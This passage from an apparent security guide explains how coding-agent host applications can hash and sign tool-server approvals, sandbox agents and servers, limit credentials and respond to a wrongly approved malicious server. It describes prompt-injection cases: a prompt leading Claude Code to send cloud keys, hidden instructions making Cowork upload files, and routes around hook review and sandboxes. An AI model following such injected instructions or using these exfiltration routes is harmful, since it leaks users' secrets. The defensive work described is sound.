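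A user who approves a remote server is mostly trusting its operator, much as trusting a folder means trusting the project's contributors. A new owner, a stolen administrator password or an unannounced policy change can make that trust misplaced without changing any text that the host application could compare.

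## How can an approval be tied to what was approved?

If an approval record contains only a folder's path or a server's name, the host application can't use it to detect a changed command. The researchers who reported stale approvals proposed much the same fix, storing a content hash with the approval and computing it again before each start. Belt would hash a server's command, arguments, environment variables, address and connection type. Breen, of Immersive Labs, would hash every file that the agent treats as executable configuration, and Mindgard would add the scripts those files refer to. Cursor's fix and Codex's hook review show that products can include such a check. But the proposals are only a few lines long and leave open many choices that affect what the check catches and how often it interrupts people.

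### The procedure

Combining the proposals and filling in the gaps gives this procedure for a host application:

1. Collect every project setting that can start a process or widen what the agent may do without asking. This includes launch entries, hooks, lists of pre-approved tool calls, environment variables, and settings that loosen the sandbox or redirect requests to the model.
2. Put each entry in a standard form, so that spacing and the order of fields make no difference.
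3. Compute a content hash of the standard form and of the project files that the command runs.
4. When the user approves the entry, store the hash and the approved text outside the project, where the agent can't write.
5. Before each start, including an automatic restart, read the configuration again and recompute the hash.
6. If the hash matches, start the server. If it differs, start nothing. Show the old and new text and who changed it, and ask for approval with "no" as the default.
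7. After a yes, store the new hash and text. After a no, or no answer, leave the server off and let the session continue without it.

Developers are likely to miss something in step 1. Researchers at Datadog Security Labs got around Codex's hook review by using a launch entry instead, and they call hooks and skills "only two of many possible execution paths". A fixed list of risky files also goes out of date whenever the agent gains a feature. Putting the check in the one part of the program that starts processes for a project is safer, because no new feature can then bypass it.

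The application must also check every place it reads from. Belt found that Claude Code looked for `.mcp.json` in the current folder and every folder above it. A check limited to the project folder would miss entries in the folders above it.

Instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` are a borderline case. Mindgard counts them among the risky files because their text enters the model's context. But they don't start processes by themselves, teams edit them often, and a reader can't easily judge whether a paragraph of guidance is dangerous. Leaving them out of the approval keeps prompts rare, but it also leaves a gap in protection for users who have turned off call approval.

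Step 4 stores the text as well as the hash because nobody can recover the text from the hash. Git often has the old version, but not if nobody committed it or someone has since rewritten the project's history.

### A one-word change to `orders-db`

Suppose the web-shop team keeps its server in the repository again. In standard form, with the fields in alphabetical order and no spaces between them, the launch entry is one line:

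```json
{"args":["tools/orders-db.js","--database","test"],"command":"node"}
```

The host application computes a hash of this line with SHA-256, a widely used function whose result is usually written as 64 characters. In this example, the hash begins with `7c1e40b9` (all hashes here are invented). When the developer approves the server on 2 March, the application stores the line and its hash along with the server's name and the project's path.

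In May a colleague changes one word:

```json
{"args":["tools/orders-db.js","--database","live"],"command":"node"}
```

The new hash begins with `d2086fa3`. It has no visible relation to the old one, because even a tiny change to the text produces an unrelated hash. The application leaves the server off and shows this prompt:

```text
The command for "orders-db" has changed since you approved it on 2 March.

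  Approved:  node tools/orders-db.js --database test
  Now:       node tools/orders-db.js --database live

^^^^
  File:      .mcp.json
  Changed:   6 May, by "Jonas Weber" (name not verified)

The server is off. If you approve, it will run with your user rights.

  > Keep it off        Approve this version        Open the file
```

The developer can see in a few seconds that the question is about real customers' orders.

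The application can show the user a shortened hash but has to compare all 64 characters. An attacker who writes both a harmless and a harmful entry only needs to find a pair that matches in the characters compared. If the application compared only the first eight characters (32 bits), this would take roughly 2¹⁶ (65,000) attempts, which a laptop can easily make. With all 256 bits, it would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which no computer can perform.

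### What the prompt should show

The approval prompt has to show the complete command, as SEP-1024 already requires for one-click installation, and match what the application will use. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) tested eight ways of planting instructions in the information a tool server sends. All eight reached the model, and one was invisible in the approval view. Rashidi concludes that an approval view must match the delivered text byte for byte. The view can do this by showing a visible mark for any character it can't display.

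Mindgard would take the name of the person who made the change from the project's Git history. The developer would then know whom to ask, but the name is weak evidence of who made the change because committers set it themselves. The prompt should label the name as unverified unless the commit has a valid signature. It should also show when a change is uncommitted, because the agent or another program on the same computer may have made it.

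Refusing should also cause the user little disruption. Breen would revoke trust in the folder after a change, so a developer who refused a new database setting might lose the agent as well. A separate record for each server lets the developer keep `orders-db` off and go on working, which reduces the pressure to approve it.

The user must be able to see that a server is off, because a developer who doesn't know why a tool has stopped working may well turn off the approval check. Aident's *Codex Desktop Project Hooks Not Running?* describes a project hook that Codex's desktop app silently skipped even though the user had trusted the project. The hook ran only after the user opened the command-line version, approved the exact definition there and restarted the desktop app.

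Nobody can answer an approval prompt in a headless run. Instead, the job's owner can put the approved hashes in the build server's own settings, outside the repository, and any tool server with a different hash stays off. OpenAI's *Hooks* describes a looser arrangement for Codex, in which a command-line option skips hook review for one run. This is convenient, but it removes the comparison with what was approved. OpenAI intends the option, which has "dangerously" in its name, for automated jobs that vet their hooks elsewhere.

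### How many prompts a small team would see

None of the three proposals includes a count of prompts, so this estimate rests on assumptions about the web-shop team. Four developers share one repository and work 230 days a year. Someone edits a launch entry once a month, edits a server's script twice a month and updates a server's lock file once a week. Each of these changes prompts each developer once. Each developer also opens the agent four times a day, and at least one project file has changed each time.

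| What the hash covers | Prompts per developer in a year | Prompts for the team in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Launch entries | 12 | 48 |
| Launch entries and server scripts | 36 | 144 |
| Launch entries, server scripts and lock file | 88 | 352 |
| The whole project folder | 920 | 3,680 |

Hashing the whole folder would produce about 77 times as many prompts as hashing only the launch entries. Nearly all of them would be about ordinary program code, so developers would soon stop reading them. The check is practical only if it is limited to files that affect what starts automatically.

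In the third row, the lock file accounts for 52 of each developer's 88 prompts. If one developer reviewed it for everyone, the team's total would fall from 352 to 196. The other machines would need proof that the approval came from the reviewer, since a project must not be able to approve itself. The reviewer could provide that proof by signing the approved hash with a key those machines already trust.

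### How far to follow a command

Codex's hook review hashes only the hook's definition, and Datadog Security Labs notes that it doesn't cover the contents of files the definition refers to. In OpenAI's own examples, hook definitions run Python scripts from the project's `.codex/hooks` folder. A colleague could therefore edit one of these scripts and change what an approved hook does without changing the hash.

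For `orders-db`, the application can also hash `tools/orders-db.js`, since the launch entry names that file. But the script may load other files, and those may load more. Some commands don't name a script. If the entry ran `npm run orders`, the real command would be in another file, `package.json`, under the label `orders`. Hashing only the entry would then be approving by name again, because the command in `package.json` could change without changing the hash. An application can handle common launchers like `npm`, but it can't identify in advance every file that every program will load, because a program can decide which files to load while it is running.

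A team can limit what the application checks by giving each server its own folder, such as `tools/orders-db/`. The application hashes the folder and the server's lock file together, so changes to the shop's web pages don't trigger approval prompts. This keeps the check manageable, but it could miss changes to code that the server loads from elsewhere.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) proposes a stricter check for tools written in Python. Each tool gets a certificate with hashes of its compiled code, its source and its dependencies. The certificate also specifies where the tool may load code from and which environment variables it may receive. The system recomputes the hashes when the server starts and again at every call, and aborts the call if anything differs. This would catch a change in the middle of a session. However, the check would need changes to work on a Node.js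 server like `orders-db`, and it couldn't check a remote server whose code the user doesn't have.

### Environment variables and the search path

The command `node` names a program but doesn't give its location on the disk, so the operating system looks through a list of folders, called the search path, and runs the first program with that name. Datadog's researchers replaced Git by changing this list. A project could do the same to replace the program that runs `orders-db` without changing its launch entry.

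The application should therefore find `node` when the user approves the server, store its full path, and ignore any search path that comes from the project. It could also hash the `node` program, but every routine update of Node.js would then trigger a prompt for every server that uses it.

How to hash other variables depends on what they do. If an argument contains `${ORDERS_DB}`, its value determines which database the server opens, so the application should fill it in before computing the hash. A new password doesn't change what runs, so the hash can include the password variable's name and leave out its value. Leaving out the value also prevents a thief who gets the record from testing guesses at a short password against the hash.

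The project must not control which values count as secret, or an attacker could hide a change of database by labelling its address a password. The application can always compare values that end up in the command, the arguments or an address, and let only the user exempt other variables. In an earlier version of `orders-db`, one variable held both the database's address and its password. The team would have to split it in two so that changing the address triggers a prompt but changing the password doesn't.

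### Formatting, branches and the user's own edits

The repaired version of Cursor asks for approval again even if someone only adds a space. Using a standard form avoids such prompts, and a published scheme for JSON already defines one, with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing. Bernstein's *MCP server signing and supply-chain scan*, the documentation of an open-source program that runs coding agents, describes signatures computed over this form.

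A standard form should remove only differences that can't affect what runs. It has to keep the order of arguments, because programs often depend on it. The version of Claude Code that Belt tested removed too much, treating `orders-db` and `orders.db` as the same server name.

If the application remembers several approved hashes for one server, developers don't face a prompt at every branch switch, but old approvals accumulate. They could expire after, say, 30 days without use, and the team could withdraw a version by listing its hash in a project file. Letting a project withdraw approvals is fairly safe, as long as it can never grant them. Claude Code's `disabledMcpjsonServers` already works this way. The application would have to keep its own copy of the withdrawal, because the project file on an old branch won't list it.

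The application can't safely skip the prompt when the developer edits the configuration file, because the file doesn't record who made a change, and an exemption for the developer's edits would also cover the agent's. If the developer adds a server through the application's own settings screen, the application can treat that as an approval, provided the agent can't operate the screen. After an edit by hand, a single prompt at the next start is a small interruption, because the developer will recognise the change.

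### A change between the check and the start

If the application hashes `.mcp.json` and then reads the file again to start the server, someone could change it between the two reads. A simple fix for a launch entry is to read the file once, keep the contents in memory, and use that copy for both the hash and the launch.

Scripts are harder to protect, because `node` opens `tools/orders-db.js` itself after the check. The application can copy the checked files to a folder that neither the project nor the agent can write to, and run the copy. This also protects files that the server loads later in the session. Scripts often look for other files by paths relative to their own location, so the application has to copy the server's whole folder, which is another reason to give each server its own folder.

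### Who can write to the approval record

Breen concedes that an attacker with access to the machine could also change the stored hashes. This matters less if the attacker can already run programs as the user, because they then don't need a tool server's approval.

The agent is a more serious concern because planted instructions may lead it to edit a file even when it can't run an attacker's program directly. Codex keeps its hook approvals in `~/.codex/config.toml`, the same file where it registered an attacker's server in Forever Security's test. Other software can also write approvals there. For example, the add-on sidekick for the text editor Neovim does this so that its users can skip Codex's review screen. Its purpose is legitimate, but it shows that an entry in the file doesn't prove a person reviewed the hook.

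The approval record therefore belongs in a separate file that the agent's tools and sandbox can't change. The application could also authenticate each entry with a secret key, kept out of the agent's reach, so that it can detect entries written by anything else. To protect the record from other software with the user's full rights, a company can have an administrator's account own the file, but employees would then need the administrator's help to approve a new server.

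### Packages and plugins

If the launch entry runs a published package through `npx`, the approval record also needs the package's exact version, its content hash and the hash of its lock file.

An application can pin dozens of packages by storing a single hash of their lock file. If the lock file lists a content hash for each package, changing any package requires changing its listed hash, which changes the hash of the lock file. This works only if the installer follows the lock file, as it did for Corelight's frozen servers.

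The application should first download the package, then hash it, compare the hash with the one in the approval record, and run the code only if they match. The agents affected by Plugin4Shell skipped the comparison. If a launcher such as `npx` downloads and starts a package in one step, the application can't compare the hashes before the code runs, so it is better to install the package separately, as Corelight did, and have the launch entry start the installed copy.

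A prompt about a new package can't be as clear as the one about `test` and `live`. The developer learns almost nothing about the code from seeing the version change from 2.3.1 to 2.4.0. The prompt could also show the release date and any change of publisher. The release date is useful because hijacked packages are often removed within hours. A team that waits a few days after a release before updating will avoid many of them, though it will also get security fixes later.

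### Hashes of tool definitions

Tool definitions need a separate record because a local server sends them only after it starts. When the user approves a server's tools, the application hashes each tool's name, description, input format and annotations. At every connection, and whenever it fetches a new list, it checks the definitions against these hashes before passing them to the model. A new or changed tool stays unavailable until the user reviews it, while the server's other tools keep working. The add-on *mcpseal* already does something similar from outside the host application.

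The standard form can ignore the order of fields here too, but it must preserve the exact wording of descriptions. The model reads them, so even a small edit may change what the model does.

Rashidi's tests confirm that the protocol doesn't provide this check. After the test client approved a harmless definition, the server could replace it without triggering a new approval. This happened with three independently developed server libraries. Rashidi wrote the client for the experiment, so the result shows what the protocol allows, not how a particular editor behaves.

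### Signed definitions and ETDI

A hash shows that a definition has changed but not who changed it. A digital signature can add this information. The publisher creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, in which publishers sign each MCP tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions.

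When a host application receives a signed definition, it first checks the signature and rejects the tool if the check fails. What it does next depends on the user's earlier approval:

| Definition received | What the application does |
|---|---|
| First one for this tool | Asks for approval |
| Same version, same hash | Accepts it without a prompt |
| Same version, different hash | Warns of tampering and asks again |
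| Higher version | Asks for approval of the new version |
| Lower version | Allows, warns or blocks, depending on its policy |

"Tampering" is probably the wrong word in the third row. The signature was valid, so the publisher, or someone with the publisher's key, signed two different texts under one version number. That is more suspicious than an ordinary update, and the prompt should include the reason.

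The choice in the last row needs a firmer rule. An attacker who can't forge a signature may still be able to send an old definition that the publisher signed, perhaps one it later withdrew because of a flaw. For this case, the simplified code in *ETDI* contains only a warning and a placeholder, and then stores the older version as approved. A safer default is to block the older version until the user decides.

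Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary wallpaper tool. The user approves it, and weeks later the provider changes its code to search the user's documents for financial information, still calling it version 1.0. ETDI might not detect this, because the provider could leave the signed definition unchanged, and the signature and hash would still match. ETDI's rules require a new version when the tool's functions change, but a dishonest provider can ignore them. The definition can also include a hash of the tool's interface to the service behind it, but this helps only if that interface changes.

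ETDI has two optional additions that could limit such a tool. One uses OAuth, a common standard for granting access to online accounts, to restrict the tool to approved permissions. The other checks each call against a policy that can depend on the user, the time or the data involved. Neither stops a local server's own code from opening files without a call.

For a local server, ETDI protects what the model reads but not the server's launch, which happens first. Bhatt and colleagues provide demonstration code but no measurements of delay, number of prompts or attacks blocked. They acknowledge that publishers would have to manage keys, that some checks would slow calls, and that ETDI would need wide adoption to be useful.

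### Signing projects in 2026

Several projects have since built or specified parts of this. Assay's draft *Tool Signing Specification v1* (2026) gives each tool definition a signature that an application can check offline. The public key may come with the definition only if the user's policy explicitly allows it. This restriction is sensible because an attacker can sign a definition and supply the matching key. According to Assay's *ADR-011* (2026), signing with local keys was working by February, but support for Sigstore, a public system for signing software and logging the signatures, was still to come.

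Bernstein checks earlier than ETDI does. Before starting a server, it verifies the signature on the server's manifest, a file that describes the server, and scans the server for known types of attack. Users can choose to get only a warning when a check fails. That makes adoption easier, since many servers have no signature, but it also lets servers that fail the checks start.

In *MCPS*, Sharif (2026) proposed signing tool definitions and every message without changing the core protocol. *MCPS* is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards. Sharif revised it in August 2026, and it expires in February 2027 unless renewed. It isn't a standard, and a draft is little indication of whether host applications will adopt the idea.

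*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, March 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that the protocol requires neither a cryptographic identity for servers nor protection against changed content. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) recommends signed packages or tool definitions "where feasible". That qualifier is fair, because a host application that rejected every unsigned server today would probably reject most of the servers people use.

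### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a particular private key signed exactly this text or program, and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the program is harmless. If a publisher unknowingly includes a hijacked library in a release, the signature covers the library too.

Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, tested four harmful tools that had valid signatures. The host checked each signature against a stored publisher key. Three of the tools leaked planted data in all three trials, and the fourth sent nothing because its harmful code was inactive in that set-up. One of the three that leaked did the text recognition it advertised while hiding data from earlier calls in its requests to a permitted service. The researchers designed the tools to pass the signature check, so the result shows that a signed tool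 can still leak data but doesn't measure how often signed tools are harmful.

In a post, the Agentic AI Foundation discusses running MCP's policy checks inside protected hardware and signing a record of each tool call. It writes that such evidence "narrows the set of parties you have to trust" but doesn't prove that the policy is the right one.

Knowing who published a tool can still prevent some attacks. A user who required Postmark's own signature would never have installed `postmark-mcp`, which came from someone else. But if the user had accepted the actual publisher's key at the start, the harmful update could have arrived with a valid signature.

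A host application shouldn't accept every later update just because the same publisher signed it. Doing so would remove most prompts, but it would turn the user's approval of one release into lasting trust in the publisher, much as folder trust covers whatever a project's contributors add later. ETDI avoids this by requiring the user to approve each new version. A team may reasonably skip reapproval for a supplier it already trusts with the same data, provided it makes that choice separately from approving the first release.

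## What limits the damage when a wrong approval is given?

A developer can approve something harmful even when the host application shows the exact change, stores the right hash and asks at the right moment. Suppose a thief steals a web-shop developer's access token and uses it to propose a new version of `tools/orders-db.js` that answers questions about orders correctly but also searches the computer for keys and sends them to the thief. The thief describes the change as a way to speed up queries, and a colleague merges it. Another developer then reads the prompt about the changed script and approves the new version. The thief's code now runs with that developer's permissions whenever the agent starts.

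Better approval prompts can't rule out a wrong approval, so the remaining defences limit what an approved program can reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes an internal exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work, but one step had the agent send the employee's Amazon cloud keys to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the employee had started the task, a check on whether the agent was following its user's wishes found nothing wrong. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped this. The result applies to one prompt and isn't a general failure rate. A malicious tool server is in some ways worse, though, because its own code can read the keys without going through a model.

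### What a sandbox confines

In a sandbox, the operating system checks each attempt to open a file or a connection, regardless of why the program made it. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, or a program called bubblewrap on Linux. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project's folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. Reading is much less restricted by default. A command can read almost the whole disk, including files that contain keys, unless the user blocks access to them.

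The file and network limits depend on each other. A program with unrestricted network access can send out any file it can read, and one with unrestricted write access can alter another program that has the network access it lacks.

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% because Claude Code can run commands inside it without asking. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox prevented, but a developer who sees fewer prompts can give each one more attention.

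Much of this protection does not cover tool servers. The table is based on documentation from June 2026 for Codex, October for Claude Code, and November for VS Code and Copilot CLI.

| Product | The agent's own commands | Local tool servers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Confined if the user turns the sandbox on | Not confined |
| Codex | Confined by default, with no network access | The documented limits are for commands |
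| Copilot CLI | Confined if the user or company turns the sandbox on | Confined by default once the sandbox is on |
| VS Code | A separate sandbox for terminal commands | Confined only if the server's entry asks for it, on macOS and Linux |
| Docker's sandboxes | The agent runs inside | Run on the host computer, outside the sandbox |
| Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work | Code runs in a virtual machine | Run on the host computer, outside the virtual machine |

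Claude Code's sandbox does not confine `orders-db`, though a developer who turns it on might reasonably expect it to. Anthropic states that local servers and hooks run with the user's full access. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex's limits apply to the commands Codex runs, such as Git and test runners. Without a similar promise about tool servers, users should assume that these run outside the sandbox. Even in Docker's product, which is built for isolation, the sandboxed agent calls local servers that run outside the sandbox, according to *MCP gateway*.

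VS Code can sandbox a single server, but only through its own configuration format. According to Microsoft, the portable `.mcp.json` file that the web-shop team uses doesn't support the setting, so the team would have to move the server's entry to `.vscode/mcp.json`. VS Code no longer prompts the user to approve a sandboxed server's calls, so loose limits can leave the user with less protection than having no sandbox.

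Copilot CLI covers servers best, though its defaults favour convenience. According to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, the sandbox by default allows outgoing internet connections and lets programs read developer tools' settings, including stored package registry tokens. The replaced `orders-db` couldn't search the whole home folder, but it could send out a token that lets the team publish packages. Users can turn off both kinds of access, and then have to list the folders and sites their builds need.

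Willison (2026) complains that makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly, so it is hard to know how much to trust them. Anyone choosing a product because of its sandbox should therefore look for a clear statement of how the sandbox applies to tool servers.

### Why tool servers end up outside

Anthropic originally ran local servers inside Cowork's virtual machine but later moved them out. Anthropic says the servers were harder to audit inside the machine, their dependencies broke when the machine's software was updated, and some had to work with programs on the user's computer, such as databases. It now treats a local server like any other software the user chooses to install. These are real difficulties, but the decision leaves code from many publishers outside the virtual machine, which is the product's strongest barrier.

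In Claude Code's sandbox, most database drivers can't connect even to an allowed host, because they open their own connections and ignore the proxy. Anthropic suggests running commands that use such drivers outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the company's open-source sandbox program can also wrap a tool server. But if it wrapped the order-database server, `orders-db`, the server probably couldn't reach its database. A container with a firewall that filters by network address would suit `orders-db` better.

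### How data and code get out of a sandbox

Attackers can steal data through a destination that the network rules allow. Cowork's rules permitted connections to Anthropic's service, which the product needs. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could give Claude hidden instructions and an attacker's key for that service. Claude then uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account, and the proxy let the upload through because the rules allowed that address. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests with the token issued to the user's Cowork virtual machine.

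Anthropic now treats allowing a domain as permission to use everything the domain offers. If the web-shop team allows `github.com` so a server can download code, the thief's script may be able to upload the team's files to a repository there. Claude Code's proxy also relies on the hostname a program supplies and by default doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to disguise its destination.

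If the thief's server can write to the project, it has a slower way out of the sandbox. It could add a line to the shop's tests and wait for the developer to run them in an ordinary terminal, which isn't sandboxed. Claude Code prevents sandboxed commands from changing `.mcp.json`, its own settings, Git hooks and several other files that start programs. It can't protect the tests the same way, because the agent's job is to edit code. A database server doesn't need to edit code, so the team can give it read-only access to the project or none at all.

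Sandboxes also let some commands run outside them by design. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may try it again outside. If the user has an old "always allow" rule for that command, the second attempt runs without a prompt. In Copilot CLI, a command that the user allows to bypass the sandbox runs with its ordinary environment, which can contain real secrets, according to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*. Users of either product can turn off these retries, but some commands then won't run.

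Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a program the sandbox requires is missing, unless the user or an administrator sets `failIfUnavailable`. The Copilot app refuses to run a command when the sandbox can't start, which is the safer default because a broken sandbox then can't go unnoticed.

### A separate place for unfamiliar projects

Developers can avoid sorting commands from servers by putting the whole agent behind one barrier. The agent, its servers, its hooks and the programs they start then share the same limits. There are several ways to build the barrier:

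- A separate user account on the same computer costs nothing. The main account's private files are out of reach if their permissions are set correctly, but the network isn't restricted.
- A container gives programs their own view of the disk and can have its own firewall. It shares the core of the operating system with the host, so a flaw there may let a program out.
- A virtual machine has an operating system of its own, which makes escape harder. It takes more memory and starts more slowly.
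- A machine in the cloud keeps the laptop's files out of reach entirely. GitHub (2026) began a public preview of such sandboxes for Copilot in June, alongside its local ones.

A container protects only what is kept outside it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs without its own sandbox in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's login. A developer who copies their login keys into the container for convenience exposes them to the same theft. Giving the container access to Docker's control socket is worse, because a program inside can use the socket to take over the host.

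Isolation also hides activity from a company's security software. When companies evaluated Cowork, their monitoring tools showed a single process and none of the activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. Isolation is usually still worthwhile for an unfamiliar project, because an intruder confined to an empty virtual machine, even if undetected, can do less damage than a detected one with access to the company's keys.

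### Credentials that are worth little to a thief

The replaced server needs a database password to do its advertised job, so the thief will get one, but the team can decide what that password gives access to. If the account can only read two tables in the test database, the thief can copy only made-up orders. Reusing the main account to save time would have exposed every customer's data.

Short-lived tokens limit the damage mainly after a malicious server is cut off, because until then it receives each replacement. If a token lasts an hour, a stolen copy stops working within an hour of the cutoff, whereas a stolen permanent password works until someone notices and changes it. Short-lived tokens require a service to issue them, which a small team may not have.

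Claude Code and Copilot CLI can also give a program a placeholder instead of a real key. The program sends the placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real key if the destination is on a list. A stolen placeholder is useless elsewhere, but a malicious program can still make requests through the proxy while it runs. Copilot CLI extends this protection to sandboxed tool servers, while Claude Code applies it only to sandboxed shell commands.

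Placeholders would not work for `orders-db`. GitHub explains that the proxy inserts real keys only into the headers of encrypted web requests, and a database driver sends its password differently. The database account's narrow permissions therefore have to limit the damage.

Every other key, such as a token for publishing packages, should stay out of the server's environment. Claude Code has a setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`, that removes credentials from the environment of every process it starts, sandboxed or not. The setting doesn't protect keys stored in files, so an unconfined server could still read the developer's cloud credentials from the home folder.

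OpenAI applies the same principle in two services. Codex's cloud version makes a project's secrets available while it installs software and removes them before the agent starts, though a tampered installation step could still read them. Developers who connect their own machines to OpenAI's agent service get a key that can only connect an environment. OpenAI warns that code written by the agent can read this key and advises keeping the application's main key elsewhere.

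### Rules that a project cannot override

Individual developers forget settings, and a project's files may change them. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, for example, a project's settings could allow retries outside the sandbox even if the user had forbidden them. Project settings can no longer override the user's choice. An administrator can also require the sandbox, and Claude Code then ignores project settings that loosen it.

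Central settings still have gaps that an administrator has to close one by one. Claude Code replaces a user's on-off settings with the company's but merges their lists, so a developer can add domains to the company's list unless the administrator also sets `allowManagedDomainsOnly`. Copilot CLI lets a company require sandboxing, but users can turn it off for the rest of a session if the policy permits bypasses.

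GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced company-wide network rules for the agent in April. An administrator can stop individual repositories from adding exceptions, though the default leaves that choice to each repository. GitHub notes that the firewall doesn't apply to tool servers or to the agent's setup steps, so it wouldn't limit the damage from a wrongly approved tool server.

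Companies can also restrict which servers start. GitHub's *Copilot CLI supports custom registry based MCP allowlists* (2026) describes a preview in which a company keeps its own registry and Copilot CLI blocks servers that aren't in it. The protection depends on what the application compares when it checks a server against the list.

If the company's list of permitted tools contains only names, a different program can run under the name `orders-db`, as in GitHub's early policy for VS Code. A list of commands prevents this, because `node tools/orders-db.js` has to match in full. But it wouldn't have stopped the thief in the example, who changed the script and left the command alone. It also doesn't detect changes to an unpinned package run through `npx`. A list of content hashes that covers the script and its packages permits only the version someone reviewed.

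A more exact list takes more work to maintain. An administrator enters a server's name once, but has to add a new hash for every release, including urgent security fixes. If approval takes a week, developers will find ways around it, perhaps by running the server from a terminal. A sensible policy is to require hashes for servers that handle production data and accept exact commands for the rest.

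Remote servers have no program to hash. A list can contain a server's web address, which is much harder to imitate than a name, but the operator can still change what the server does. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its directory for this reason, and advises trying any others on made-up data first. Even a reviewed connector can deliver a harmful document that someone else wrote.

### Build servers

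In a headless run nobody can refuse a server, so the job itself has to be set up to limit the damage. The web-shop team can split its automated work into two jobs. The first handles pull requests from outsiders, and its agent reads the proposed code and writes comments. This job has no deployment keys, cannot reach the office network and blocks the project's tool servers. The second job has the keys and uses `orders-db`, and it runs only on code that a team member has reviewed.

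For the job on outsiders' code, Codex has a mode that can read files but not change them and never asks for approval. The mode restricts only the agent's own actions, so the team still has to block the project's servers separately. The agent also needs a key to reach its model, which makes that secret hard to remove. The team can use a separate key for this job, with a low spending limit, and keep it out of reach of anything the project starts.

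Each run should also get a fresh machine. If both jobs share a folder of downloaded packages, a stranger's pull request could put malicious code there that the trusted job later runs. Fresh machines make builds slower because each build has to download its packages again.

A rule that requires a second reviewer for changes to `.mcp.json` before the agent runs should also cover the `.claude`, `.codex` and `.vscode` folders, the build definitions and the server's own script, the last because of the thief's change. The code-hosting service has to read this list of files from the main branch, or a pull request could remove an entry. The rule still fails if the reviewer misses the harmful line, as the colleague did here.

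### Noticing an intruder

Agent logs cover only part of what a tool server does. Codex can export a record of each tool decision, including the result and whether a person or a configuration rule approved it, but the export is off by default. OpenAI says its security team uses such records to see which tool servers employees use and how often the sandbox blocks something, and that an AI system sorts the alerts before people review them. None of these records would show the thief's script opening a key file, because that happens inside the server's process.

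To see what an approved tool does, a company needs an operating system log of every process that the agent or a tool server starts, with the full command and parent process, and of every network connection. The log makes it easier to notice a database server that starts a command shell or contacts an unknown address. It has to be sent to another machine immediately, because a program with the user's rights may be able to delete a local copy. Such logs are expensive to store and reveal a lot about employees' work, so a small team may prefer a cheaper trap, such as a fake cloud key in the home folder that raises an alarm when someone tries to use it.

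Logs may also show nothing unusual. Anthropic warns that when hidden instructions lead an agent to send data through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

### Cleaning up after a bad approval

If the web-shop team discovers the replaced script, removing it is only the start, and the order of the other steps matters.

1. Disconnect the affected computers and stop the agent and its servers. Save the script, the configuration and the logs before changing anything.
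2. Use a different computer to revoke every key the server could have read, including those it never needed. A new key created on an affected machine may go straight to the thief.
3. Restore the old script on every branch in use, then withdraw the approval on each developer's machine. Cached packages and old branches can otherwise bring the server back.
4. Search for anything the server left behind, such as new launch entries in a user's own configuration, hooks, changed startup files or altered instructions that the agent loads in each session.
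5. Check the records of the database, the code-hosting service and the cloud account for use of the stolen keys between the first launch and their revocation.

If the server ran unconfined, reinstalling the computer is safer than relying on a search for what the server changed, because a program with the user's rights can hide changes in many places. A sandbox also reduces the cleanup. If a team with four laptops knows the server could reach only the test database, it has to replace one password instead of every key on all four.

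### The replaced server under each measure

The table assumes that the developer has approved the thief's script and that the team has taken only the measure in that row.

| Measure | What the thief's server can still reach |
|---|---|
| None | Every file the developer can read, keys in the environment, test orders, the office network and the internet |
| Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands | The same, because the server runs outside it |
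| Copilot CLI's sandbox with default settings | The project, package-registry tokens, test orders and the internet, but not the rest of the home folder |
| VS Code's sandbox for this server, with key folders blocked and a short list of domains | Files outside the blocked folders, the data its password opens and the allowed domains |
| The whole agent in a container or virtual machine, with a firewall | The project, the agent's login, test orders and anything the allowed sites accept |
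| Credentials removed from the environment | Key files, the internet, the office network and the database password that the server needs |
| A read-only account for the test database | Everything in the first row, but it can't change the orders |
| A company list of server names or commands | Everything in the first row, because neither has changed |
| A company list of hashes that covers the script | Nothing, unless the administrator approves the new version too |
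| A build job without deployment keys | On the build server, the code and possibly the model key; on laptops, everything in the first row |
| Logs and alarms | Everything in the first row until someone responds |

For a team of four, the container and the narrow database account are probably the best place to start. Together they would limit the thief to the shop's code, the agent's login and some invented orders, even if nobody recognised the harmful script. The list of hashes could keep the thief out altogether, but only if the administrator spotted the harmful script, which two developers had missed.
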